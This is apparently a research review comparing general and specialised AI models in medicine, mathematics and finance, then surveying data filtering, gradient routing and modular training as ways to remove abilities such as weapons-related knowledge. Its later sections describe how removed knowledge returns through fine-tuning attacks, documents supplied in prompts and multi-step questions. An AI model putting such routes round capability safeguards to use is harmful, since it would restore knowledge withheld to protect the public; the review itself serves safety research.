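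Superhuman performance in image reading is hard to measure because the labels often come from doctors. A model that learns from the majority vote of three radiologists may become more consistent than any one of them, but testing it against their labels measures only how well it agrees with them. Showing that it detects more than radiologists do requires independent evidence, such as a biopsy or a scan a year later. Far fewer images have such evidence, and biopsies are done mostly on patients whom a doctor already suspected of being ill.

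Taking a patient's history is hard to learn without a general model. A patient can say anything, and medical records contain only what the doctor wrote down, so they don't show how the patient would have answered other questions. Microsoft's sequential diagnosis test could serve as a kind of simulator, since a developer could let a model question its gatekeeper, which answers questions about each case, millions of times. But the gatekeeper is itself a general language model that invents some of its answers, so the model being trained would partly learn the gatekeeper's habits. It would also have to understand patients talking about jobs, meals, holidays and family quarrels, which so far has required broad pretraining.

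Treatment planning has no usable score. The result of a treatment may take years to appear, and each patient receives only one plan, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A hospital can't fail a million times to find out that a treatment is bad, as AlphaZero can with a move. Patients also want different outcomes. One person with advanced cancer wants every available month, while another would rather have fewer months and spend them at home. A narrow controller can still handle some parts of care, such as adjusting insulin to a continuous glucose reading, where feedback is quick and the target is clear.

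A developer could therefore build a set of excellent narrow tools for medicine without any general model. Combining them would not produce the system that Microsoft describes, because none of them could take a patient's medical history.

### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics is a good field for comparing specialised and general AI systems, because it suits specialised systems nearly as well as chess does. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems each summer, worth a total of 42 points. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on these problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts only valid steps, and it improves through reinforcement learning much as AlphaZero does. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which suggests additions to a diagram, with a program that makes logical deductions. According to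 Belova and colleagues, the deduction program generated 300 million machine-verified examples for the system's training.

Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Belova and colleagues say that the Alpha series has reached performance one could reasonably call superintelligent within its domain. That is fair for chess, but not for olympiad mathematics as a whole, since 58 contestants won gold medals in 2024 and so outscored the two systems. The claim is closer to the truth for olympiad geometry alone, where AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems set between 2000 and 2024 and the average gold medallist solves about 41.

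DeepMind also used a general model, Gemini, in building these specialists. It fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on. It also based AlphaGeometry 2's language model on Gemini, though it trained that model from scratch on synthetic geometry data.

In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental general reasoning model, based on marking by former medallists. In 2026, companies claimed perfect scores. How reliable such claims are depends on who marked the answers and whether the model ran before solutions appeared online, so the 2025 Gemini result is firmer evidence.

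Google trained the olympiad version of Gemini further after its general pretraining, using reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other long problems. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad questions. The result was a general model with a lot of mathematical post-training, and a medical model on a general base would be built in roughly the same way.

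General models overtook specialised systems in mathematics within a year, even though the specialised systems had a perfect automatic score to learn from. Medical diagnosis has no such score, so it would probably be harder to keep a specialised medical system ahead of general models. This does not prove that a specialised system could never have reached gold, because DeepMind changed its approach between the two contests. AlphaProof also still has the advantage that Lean can check every step of its proofs, whereas a person has to read Gemini's.

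### General models against medical and financial ones

Similar contests in medicine and finance go back to 2023. That year, Google tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori, who later led the research on MAI-DxO, and his colleagues at Microsoft then tested GPT-4 with a prompting method called Medprompt. For each new question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers, gives them to GPT-4 as examples along with reasoning GPT-4 wrote for them, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. GPT-4 scored 90.2% without medical fine-tuning, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2.

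The result in finance was much the same. In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, from 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. Later that year other researchers found that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests they tried. On ConvFinQA, which asks a chain of questions about the figures in company reports, BloombergGPT had scored 43% and GPT-4 scored more than 20 points higher. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so the comparison tests scale as much as breadth.

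In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which many doctors use, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items. A later version of the study in *Nature Medicine* tested newer general models. These beat both clinical tools in all three areas tested, according to heise online's *Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of the licensing exam questions correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. The third area was real queries from physicians.

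OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and flaws in the method. A panel of three AI models graded many of the answers, which does invite doubt. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising American physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of checking and completeness. When general models graded the answers, their rankings often differed from the physicians'. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence, whereas an earlier comparison that favoured general tools drew its questions from an organisation's own ChatGPT system. Each side did better on questions people had put to its own product, so the choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement.

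A smaller study, *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, found no substantial difference in how often the three systems suggested the right diagnosis or a plausible one, but OpenEvidence more often listed the exact diagnosis first.

Tests of models on their own, outside any product, mostly favour general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) ranked 38 models, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. MedGemma, Google's open medical model with 27 billion weights, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%, which counts against the paper's view that MedGemma's result is a sign that medical tuning pays off in small models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared medical models with general ones on the critical reading of biomedical articles,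 and found a statistically significant difference for only one pair.

None of these contests compared a general model with a specialist that lacked a general base. Med-PaLM 2 started as PaLM 2 and MedGemma as Gemma, and nearly half of BloombergGPT's corpus was general text. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, the company's chief executive has confirmed that its language model trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but that does not establish what else the model trained on. The results show that medical tuning adds little to a strong general model, at least on exam-like questions. The contests did not test how good a model could become on medical data alone.

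### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field should aim for specialists anyway. They reason that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should make more progress on one task by spending it all there than by spreading it over thousands. They add that training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each when the tasks compete for the same weights, an effect called negative transfer. Many large models already route each input to a subset of their weights, which Goldfeder and colleagues interpret as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

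Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm does well on one class of problems only by making assumptions that suit that class. The theorem is correct but gives little guidance here, because nearly all possible problems are patternless and have no practical interest. Experiments are needed to find out whether diagnosis and programming share enough structure to help each other, and the gains that mathematics training brought to programming suggest that some domains do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have structure in common. Their main empirical example is AlphaFold, which was built for a closed task.

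Their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is also broader than its name suggests. They define it as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. They recommend building it with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns generic knowledge from unlabelled data, as language models do in pretraining. The end product may be a specialist, but the learner that produces it would be extremely general, and close to the "learning to learn" that Suleyman considers a mark of superintelligence.

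Belova and colleagues make the more concrete proposal, which they call domain-specific superintelligence. They want many small models, each an expert in one field, coordinated by a small general model. Each expert would learn from an explicit map of its field, such as a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts, each stored as two things and the relation between them. A medical graph might record that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease and that kidney disease causes anaemia. Following the links from diabetes to anaemia gives a chain of reasoning with a known correct answer, so the graph supplies the unlimited practice and the clear score that medicine otherwise lacks.

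In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model from Alibaba, on 24,000 medical questions. To make the questions, they sampled chains of one to three links from a medical knowledge graph, had one Gemini model turn each chain into a multiple-choice question about an invented patient, and had a stronger Gemini model write out the reasoning. The resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, outperformed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3,675 new questions across 15 groups of diseases.

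The new test questions came from the same graph as the training questions. Dedhia and colleagues removed any training question whose whole chain matched a test question's, but deliberately allowed partial overlap so the model could learn the individual links. They also chose their own model's answers by a vote over up to 16 attempts, but recorded only the first answer from o3 and Gemini. Exams from outside the graph are a better test of how well the skill transfers.

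| Exam | QwQ-32B, one attempt | QwQ-Med-3, one attempt | QwQ-32B, with voting | QwQ-Med-3, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62% | 82.72% | 87.09% | 85.39% |
| PubMedQA | 71.00% | 76.00% | 78.02% | 78.19% |
| MedMCQA | 69.26% | 71.03% | 71.62% | 73.25% |
| Medical part of MMLU | 90.46% | 90.64% | 91.56% | 92.90% |

With voting, the medical training changed the scores by less than two points either way, and it lowered the score on MedQA. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these exams mostly test recall and that their training improves reasoning. They may be right, but the evidence for better reasoning comes from questions made from the graph.

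The follow-up, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* by Kansal and Jha (2026), added reinforcement learning and used a smaller general model, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. The model answered 83.6% of the same test correctly, up from 76.0% with supervised training alone. It did best on chains of five links, which were longer than any in its training. It scored 89.3% on these, beating GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though the test has only 225 questions of that length.

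The reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1.5 for mentioning the concepts on the graph's chain in any order. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that names every concept on the chain scores 0.5, while a correct answer that reaches the diagnosis by another route scores 0.1. Accuracy still rose, but the training rewards reasoning that follows the graph, and a real patient may have a condition or combination of conditions that the graph does not contain. Dedhia and colleagues list this fixed vocabulary as a limitation and say that producing open-ended tasks that carry over to real use remains a significant challenge.

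The graph turns medicine into a closed domain by leaving out its open-ended parts, such as taking a history and weighing a patient's wishes, which it does not represent as chains of linked facts. Both medical models also began as general models, so their abilities are probably broader than the narrow use their makers intend.

At least one language model is narrow by construction, but its task is far simpler than medical diagnosis. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) present Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million weights, about 850 times fewer than QwQ-32B. They trained it from scratch on a single engineering problem, how a thick beam bends under load. They describe its performance as near perfect, reporting that all its outputs had the correct structure and that its perplexity was 1.08, which means it typically gave the right next token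 a probability of about 93%. Neither figure shows that its engineering answers are correct. The model's abilities are firmly limited because it was trained only on beams. But its training data came from a validated physics solver, so engineers could already compute the answers, and no such solver exists for diagnosing chest pain.

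## Leaving a domain out of the training data

Mini-Enedina can handle only beams because its makers trained it only on beams. A developer can apply a milder version of this idea to a general model by leaving text about one subject out of its training data. Researchers call this pretraining data filtering. It is meant to limit the model's abilities, because a model that never read about a subject should have little knowledge of it for anyone to draw out.

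### How a filter works

The developer first defines the unwanted domain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth testing. Their definition, based mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions, covers symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, pregnancy, public health and epidemiology, though many doctors would define medicine differently.

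The developer then needs a way to recognise the domain in a corpus too large for anyone to read. The usual approach is to label a small sample with a compute-heavy method and train a lighter classifier to imitate the labels. Rathi and Radford labelled their sample with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They picked out 600 features that respond to medical text. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

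The classifier scores each piece of text, and the developer leaves out any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted subject but also more harmless text.

Filters that score whole documents discard harmless text and let some of the targeted text through. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella once, and the filter must either keep the mention or lose the article. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a corpus of educational web pages, but only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Only 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so more than half of the documents passed the filter with some medical text in them.

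A token filter avoids this by changing how training counts errors. For each token *t*, it multiplies the usual error by a mask *m*:

error = − Σ mₜ × log pₜ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for that token, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still receives "insert the catheter" as input but isn't trained to predict it. Rathi and Radford call this loss masking. In a stricter version, called removal, they also replace the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

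Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, using the same amount of computing. The developer then tests both on the removed subject, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones to see how much ability the filter removed in the target subject and how much it reduced in the others.

### Three experiments

Two other groups tried filtering knowledge related to weapons out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology relevant to biological weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic models. Both groups checked their models for this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover facts that are fairly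 harmless themselves but stand in for dangerous ones.

| Study | Largest model | Text removed | Effect on the removed domain | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 8.42% of documents in the main phase, 9.36% in a shorter final phase | 43.0% to 35.4% with answer options shown, 36.3% to 24.4% without | General knowledge 44.9% to 43.2%, average of four general tests 56.1% to 55.5% |
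| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Not published | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant change in general knowledge, programming or prose |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | 18% of documents with the document filter, no figure for the main token filter | Two medical exams close to guessing | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |

O'Brien and colleagues searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document with at least two. On a test set that included web pages, this search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The version in the table discards everything flagged. In another version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the final training phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The general knowledge score stayed at 44.8%, and the score on the removed knowledge was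 about as low as before. Even the most thorough version added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

The filtered models still beat guessing when they could see the answer options, probably because the options contain hints. In the original WMDP biology questions, choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some hints may have remained. Without options to compare, the scores fell to the level of guessing, so filtering seems to have removed most of the knowledge. But the unfiltered model didn't have much of it to begin with, so this was an easier test than removing the same knowledge from a frontier model.

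Anthropic's result is much weaker. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to random guessing, so two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked as a filter. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written definition of harmful content, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model. When they added the more accurate classifier as a second step, the filtered model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than an unfiltered one. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to measure accuracy.

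Rathi and Radford achieved the cleanest separation. When asked how adults usually get botulism, their unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. The token-filtered models lost only a little biology knowledge, although biology overlaps heavily with medicine.

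This is good evidence that a developer can separate medical facts from facts in neighbouring fields. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because a model with 1.8 billion weights can't work through a hard case even when its training data includes all the medical text. If fields share reasoning but not facts, a filter that removes medical facts may leave much of a diagnostician's reasoning in place.

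### Measuring the loss as missing compute

Once a model's exam score is close to guessing, the score can't show how far the filter has set the model back. Rathi and Radford therefore also measure a compute slowdown, *k*. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's error on medical text against the computing used to train it. The error falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computing used and α is a constant that says how quickly more computing helps. They take a filtered model trained with computing C_f, look up its medical error on the unfiltered curve, and read off the computing C_b that an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The slowdown is

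k = C_f / C_b

In the largest model tested, removing medical tokens from the training data slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000, meaning the model predicted that text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30.

We can translate this into time because Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A slowdown of *k* then corresponds to

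years = log k / log 5

This gives a lag of 5.5 years for token removal and 2.1 years for document filtering. If the 7,000-fold slowdown held for a frontier model of late 2026, the model would understand medical text only as well as a frontier model from spring 2021, while its other abilities would be up to date. Epoch AI's 90% range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth puts the lag for token removal between 4.9 and 6.4 years.

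This is only a rough estimate. The formula counts only growth in computing, but developers also find better training methods and better data, so they would make up the slowdown sooner than it predicts. The slowdown is also measured from errors in predicting text, which may not match the ability to diagnose. It is sensitive to the shape of the curve, which α sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter raises the medical error by 40%. The slowdown is 1.4^(1/0.05), or about 840, if α = 0.05, but only about 270 if α = 0.06. The difference in years is smaller, 4.2 against 3.5, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the slowdown.

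The figure of 7,000 may also lie beyond the range of the data. Developers usually scale data in proportion to model size, so computing grows with the square of the number of weights. The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's main series has 61 million weights, so the largest needed only about 900 times as much computing. They probably extended the unfiltered curve to reach 7,000.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to restore the ability. Someone with the model's weights only has to fine-tune the model on medical text, without repeating 5.5 years of progress.

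### How long the gap lasts under further training

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models resisted such relearning by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers from the removed domain, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models in which the same knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals, so this result is encouraging for a hospital group that wants to adapt a model to its own records.

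In absolute terms, however, the attack took little compute and data. It ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and its 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run many more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This may be true of biological weapons, but anyone who wanted to restore a medical model's programming ability could download as much code as they needed.

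Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered ones. A 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering left a larger initial gap in bigger models, but they closed it with less fine-tuning text relative to the amount they were pretrained on.

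Two later papers suggest caution about all such numbers. *DETER* (2026), which compares a newer method with filtering on models of up to about a billion weights, notes that attacks are weaker when the attacker's optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) differs from the one used in pretraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models. Many different sets of weights can give a network identical answers but make it learn at different speeds. The paper finds that how models rank by speed of recovery can depend on which of these equivalent sets the attacker starts from, so missing information may not be the only reason the filtered models recovered slowly. This finding applies only to the runs and attack budget that the paper tested.

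### Larger models

The largest published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models appears to be the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used models with 6.9 billion weights, though the size of Anthropic's model is unknown. Companies do filter their data, but the following accounts don't show how much ability a filter removes from a large model. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of a new language model's corpus but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for later versions.

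Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments the slowdown grew with model size, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model may learn a lot from the few examples that slip through. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional scraps in its English training pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate already made the filter much less effective.

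Filtering also has to start early. Rathi and Radford found that switching the filter on 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A company that has already trained a general base model, as Microsoft has, would therefore have to pretrain another model to use filtering. Adding a subject later is easier, since a developer can train a filtered model and then teach it the missing subject for customers it trusts. A medical company, for example, could train a base model without advanced virology and make a separate version that includes it for research hospitals.

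### How a removed ability can return

A model trained without a domain can still answer questions about it when the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the removed domain and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A safeguard added in post-training stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the text.

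A model may add little when the user needs a single fact, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. But a system that can search on its own and act on what it finds may combine dozens of documents that the user would never have found or understood. A diagnostic system needs current medical literature, so a hospital would have to restrict the system's search tool to keep it from reading about other subjects.

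A model might also work out what the filter removed. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a model trained on everything in a standard test set except the facts to be forgotten. A considerable share of its answers still contained the missing facts, apparently because the remaining examples resembled them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) studied models that had learned the facts and then gone through unlearning. For five of the methods tested, questions that needed several steps of inference often recovered more than direct questions did. Supposedly forgotten facts are easier to rebuild than facts a model never saw, so this second study is only indirect evidence about filtering. But a developer who tested a filtered model only with direct questions could easily overestimate how much the filter had removed.

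The same problem is likely to be harder with skills than with facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Hacking depends partly on facts about particular software and partly on general programming skill, so a filter could remove articles about attack techniques and still leave a model able to discover them from its understanding of code. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor training methods that aim to isolate an ability can separate them cleanly.

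The little evidence available suggests that removing neighbouring subjects as well may not help much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested filters on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one removed more. When fine-tuned, the weakly filtered model relearned biology in 325 steps and the strictly filtered one in 350.

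### Removing one domain or keeping only one

All three main experiments remove one domain and keep everything else, but a medical model of the kind Microsoft describes would require removing everything except medicine. On Rathi and Radford's corpus, a document filter that kept only medicine would discard 82% of the documents instead of 18%. That corpus also has more medical text than usual. They chose it because models trained on a more ordinary selection of web pages did badly on medical tests.

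Success at leaving one domain out of the training data doesn't show that training on one domain alone would work. A model trained without medical text kept its ability in biology because the rest of the corpus still taught it English, arithmetic, chemistry and how to follow an argument. A model trained only on medical text would have to learn all of these from clinical papers and records.

There is also too little medical text. Suppose a developer plans to train on a 10-trillion-token corpus that is 5% medical. Keeping only the medical text leaves 500 billion tokens, which would have to be used 20 times to fill the same training run. Research summarised in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found diminishing returns after about four passes. The paper deals with filtering by quality, not subject, and argues that with enough computing power it can be best not to filter a language model's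 training data at all. If that also holds for filtering by subject, a medicine-only model would fall further behind general models as computing budgets grow.

None of the three studies tried to keep only one domain. Rathi and Radford came closest when they removed up to half of all tokens from the training data of models with up to 521 million weights. The heavier filters lowered performance on everything, though larger models made up for part of the loss. Even the heaviest filter removed only the half of the corpus most related to medicine and left the most varied text in place.

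As a compromise, a developer could keep medicine and the subjects that support it. Ordinary English, biology, chemistry and statistics would all have to stay, and each brings abilities outside medicine. Programming looks like the best candidate for removal, because hacking requires it and diagnosis rarely does. But removing code could also weaken the model's general reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found hints that code teaches such reasoning when they studied which training documents most influence a model's answers.

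An experiment could test this by pretraining two models, one with code and one without, giving both the same medical post-training, and comparing their diagnoses. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* ran under a compute contract worth $476,000, which would be a small sum for Microsoft. Models as small as those would diagnose poorly, so the comparison would have to be extended to larger models before we could learn much from it about a superhuman system.

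## Isolating or removing abilities inside the model

A developer who filters pretraining data must decide in advance what the model should never learn, and pretrain again for every other combination of subjects. Other methods act on the model's weights instead. Some confine a subject to weights that the developer can delete later, some train separate parts of the network on separate subjects, and unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model. As with filtering, researchers designed nearly all of these methods to remove one subject from a general model, not to keep one subject and remove the rest.

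### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

In ordinary pretraining, every piece of text can change every weight, and a gradient sets the direction and size of each change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes depending on the text. They add neurons to some layers and pretrain the model so that text on the target subject mostly changes the added neurons in those layers. Then they delete the added neurons and train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

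*Beyond Data Filtering*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, develops this into selective gradient masking. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They sorted the training text into three groups and treated each differently.

| Text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights that training changes |
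|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training described in the middle row gets the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. At the end, the researchers set those weights to zero.

Some of the unlabelled text concerns biology and can change any weight, yet little of that knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved weights predict a subject well, they also reduce the error on unlabelled text about it, which leaves the other weights less to learn. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined only the word "California" to a single internal dimension, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured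 how much knowledge leaked into the other weights of a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. With 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled, the leak equalled what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a large core that is always active and small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a company's private code. Virology text always trains the virology module but changes the core only half the time. In a fifth of the ordinary batches, training also switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without it. The developer can switch on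 any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model from one pretraining run. Filtering the training data would need a separate run for each version.

| Study | Largest model | Removed subject | Elsewhere | After retraining on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion weights | Error on virology text up by 1.69 on deletion | Error on general text up by 1.94 on deletion, but by only 0.03 after repair | Error on virology text still 0.18 above its starting level |
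| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million weights | More biology removed than with filtering, at equal general ability | Loss equal to about 5% of the training compute | Full recovery after 92 million tokens of biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion weights | Close to a filtered model | Close to a model trained on everything | Still close to a filtered model after about 0.5 million tokens |

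Deletion in the virology experiment hurt performance on general text more than on virology, so the method depended on the repair. The final rise of 0.18 in virology loss means that the model gave the right next token a probability about 17% lower than before, compared with 3% lower on general text. This difference is real but small, and it remained after retraining on only two examples. The biology result is stronger, because recovery took about two-thirds as much biology text as the model had originally seen. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token corpus, or about 137 million tokens. A model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered after 13 million tokens.

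Roland and colleagues measure ability with a compute ratio, the inverse of the compute slowdown used for filtered models. A model with a ratio of 0.6 performs as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. When they left half of the training text unlabelled, the ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering let the unlabelled half through. But in an earlier test on children's stories, the ratio for a removed topic was still 0.61 with modules, even with perfect labels, and 0.65 with filtering. Most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English, which the core has to learn anyway.

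The ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, probably because larger models learn more that is specific to each subject. This trend is encouraging for the method, but the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 billion weights and above. Because the ordinary model also improves with size, ability in a removed subject can rise even as the ratio falls. A large model with a ratio of 0.3 could know more virology than a small one with a ratio of 0.6.

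*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to larger models, but to remove unintended behaviors. The models have 8 billion weights in the reinforcement learning experiments and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The method directs the changes from this training into adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen pretrained model. A medical developer could use something similar to catch unwanted habits that post-training introduces, but it would not make the product narrow, because everything the base model learned in pretraining stays in the frozen weights.

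### Experts trained apart

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative subnetworks and a router picks a few of them for each token. If one expert learned only law, a developer could remove the model's knowledge of law by removing that expert. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an early model with one expert per domain. The domains still shared the weights that move information between tokens and the weights that represent the tokens, so disabling an expert did not guarantee that the model lost its knowledge of that domain. When Cloud and colleagues tested this design, disabling the expert removed the target ability only if they had labelled every target story.

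*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing everything the experts share. The method starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner of private data copies the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately, and trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of its own text. The owner also trains a short vector that determines when the router uses the new expert. The combined model has eight experts and 37 billion weights. Because no owner's data changed a shared weight, removing an expert removes all influence of its data. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score at writing news and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected.

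The guarantee covers data, though, and doesn't restrict the model's abilities, as a domain limit must. Every version of the model includes the public expert, which keeps whatever it learned about medicine, law or chemistry from the web. A hospital could add or withhold a medical expert, but removing every expert except the public one would still leave a general model with 7 billion weights.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also continued pretraining the public model on one kind of text at a time, with nothing frozen. This made the models narrower.

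| Model | General knowledge (guessing scores 25%) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
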